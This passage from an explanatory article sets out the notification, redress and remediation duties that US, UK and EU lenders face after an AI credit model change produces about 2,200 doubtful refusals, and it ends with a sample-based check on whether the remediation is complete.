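Beyond the notices, US federal law gives lenders no general duty to tell people that a model change led to their refusal, or to report the change to a regulator. Other duties may apply, for example if the refusals were discriminatory. Morrison Foerster points out that laws, regulations and contracts may each require notifications when AI goes wrong.

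UK duties are broader. Under the Consumer Duty, a firm that finds it has caused customers foreseeable harm must act in good faith to put it right, with redress where appropriate, even if no one has complained. It must also tell the FCA anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know, which would very probably include 2,200 doubtful refusals.

An EU lender has to consider whether the change counts as a major technology incident under DORA. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply in December 2027, it will also have to inform the system's provider and the authorities immediately if it identifies a serious incident. Serious incidents include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination laws. Lenders anywhere should notify their liability insurers early, because they can lose their cover if they give notice late.

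Under the OCC's framework, according to The Legal 500, a bank may respond to such a failure by identifying everyone affected, assessing the harm to each person and having someone independent verify that the work is complete. The lender's reviewer could pick 100 of the 2,200 reopened files at random and check that each applicant received a new decision, a correct letter and any money due. If five did not, the lender hasn't finished, because the same failure rate across all the files would leave about 110 people still waiting.
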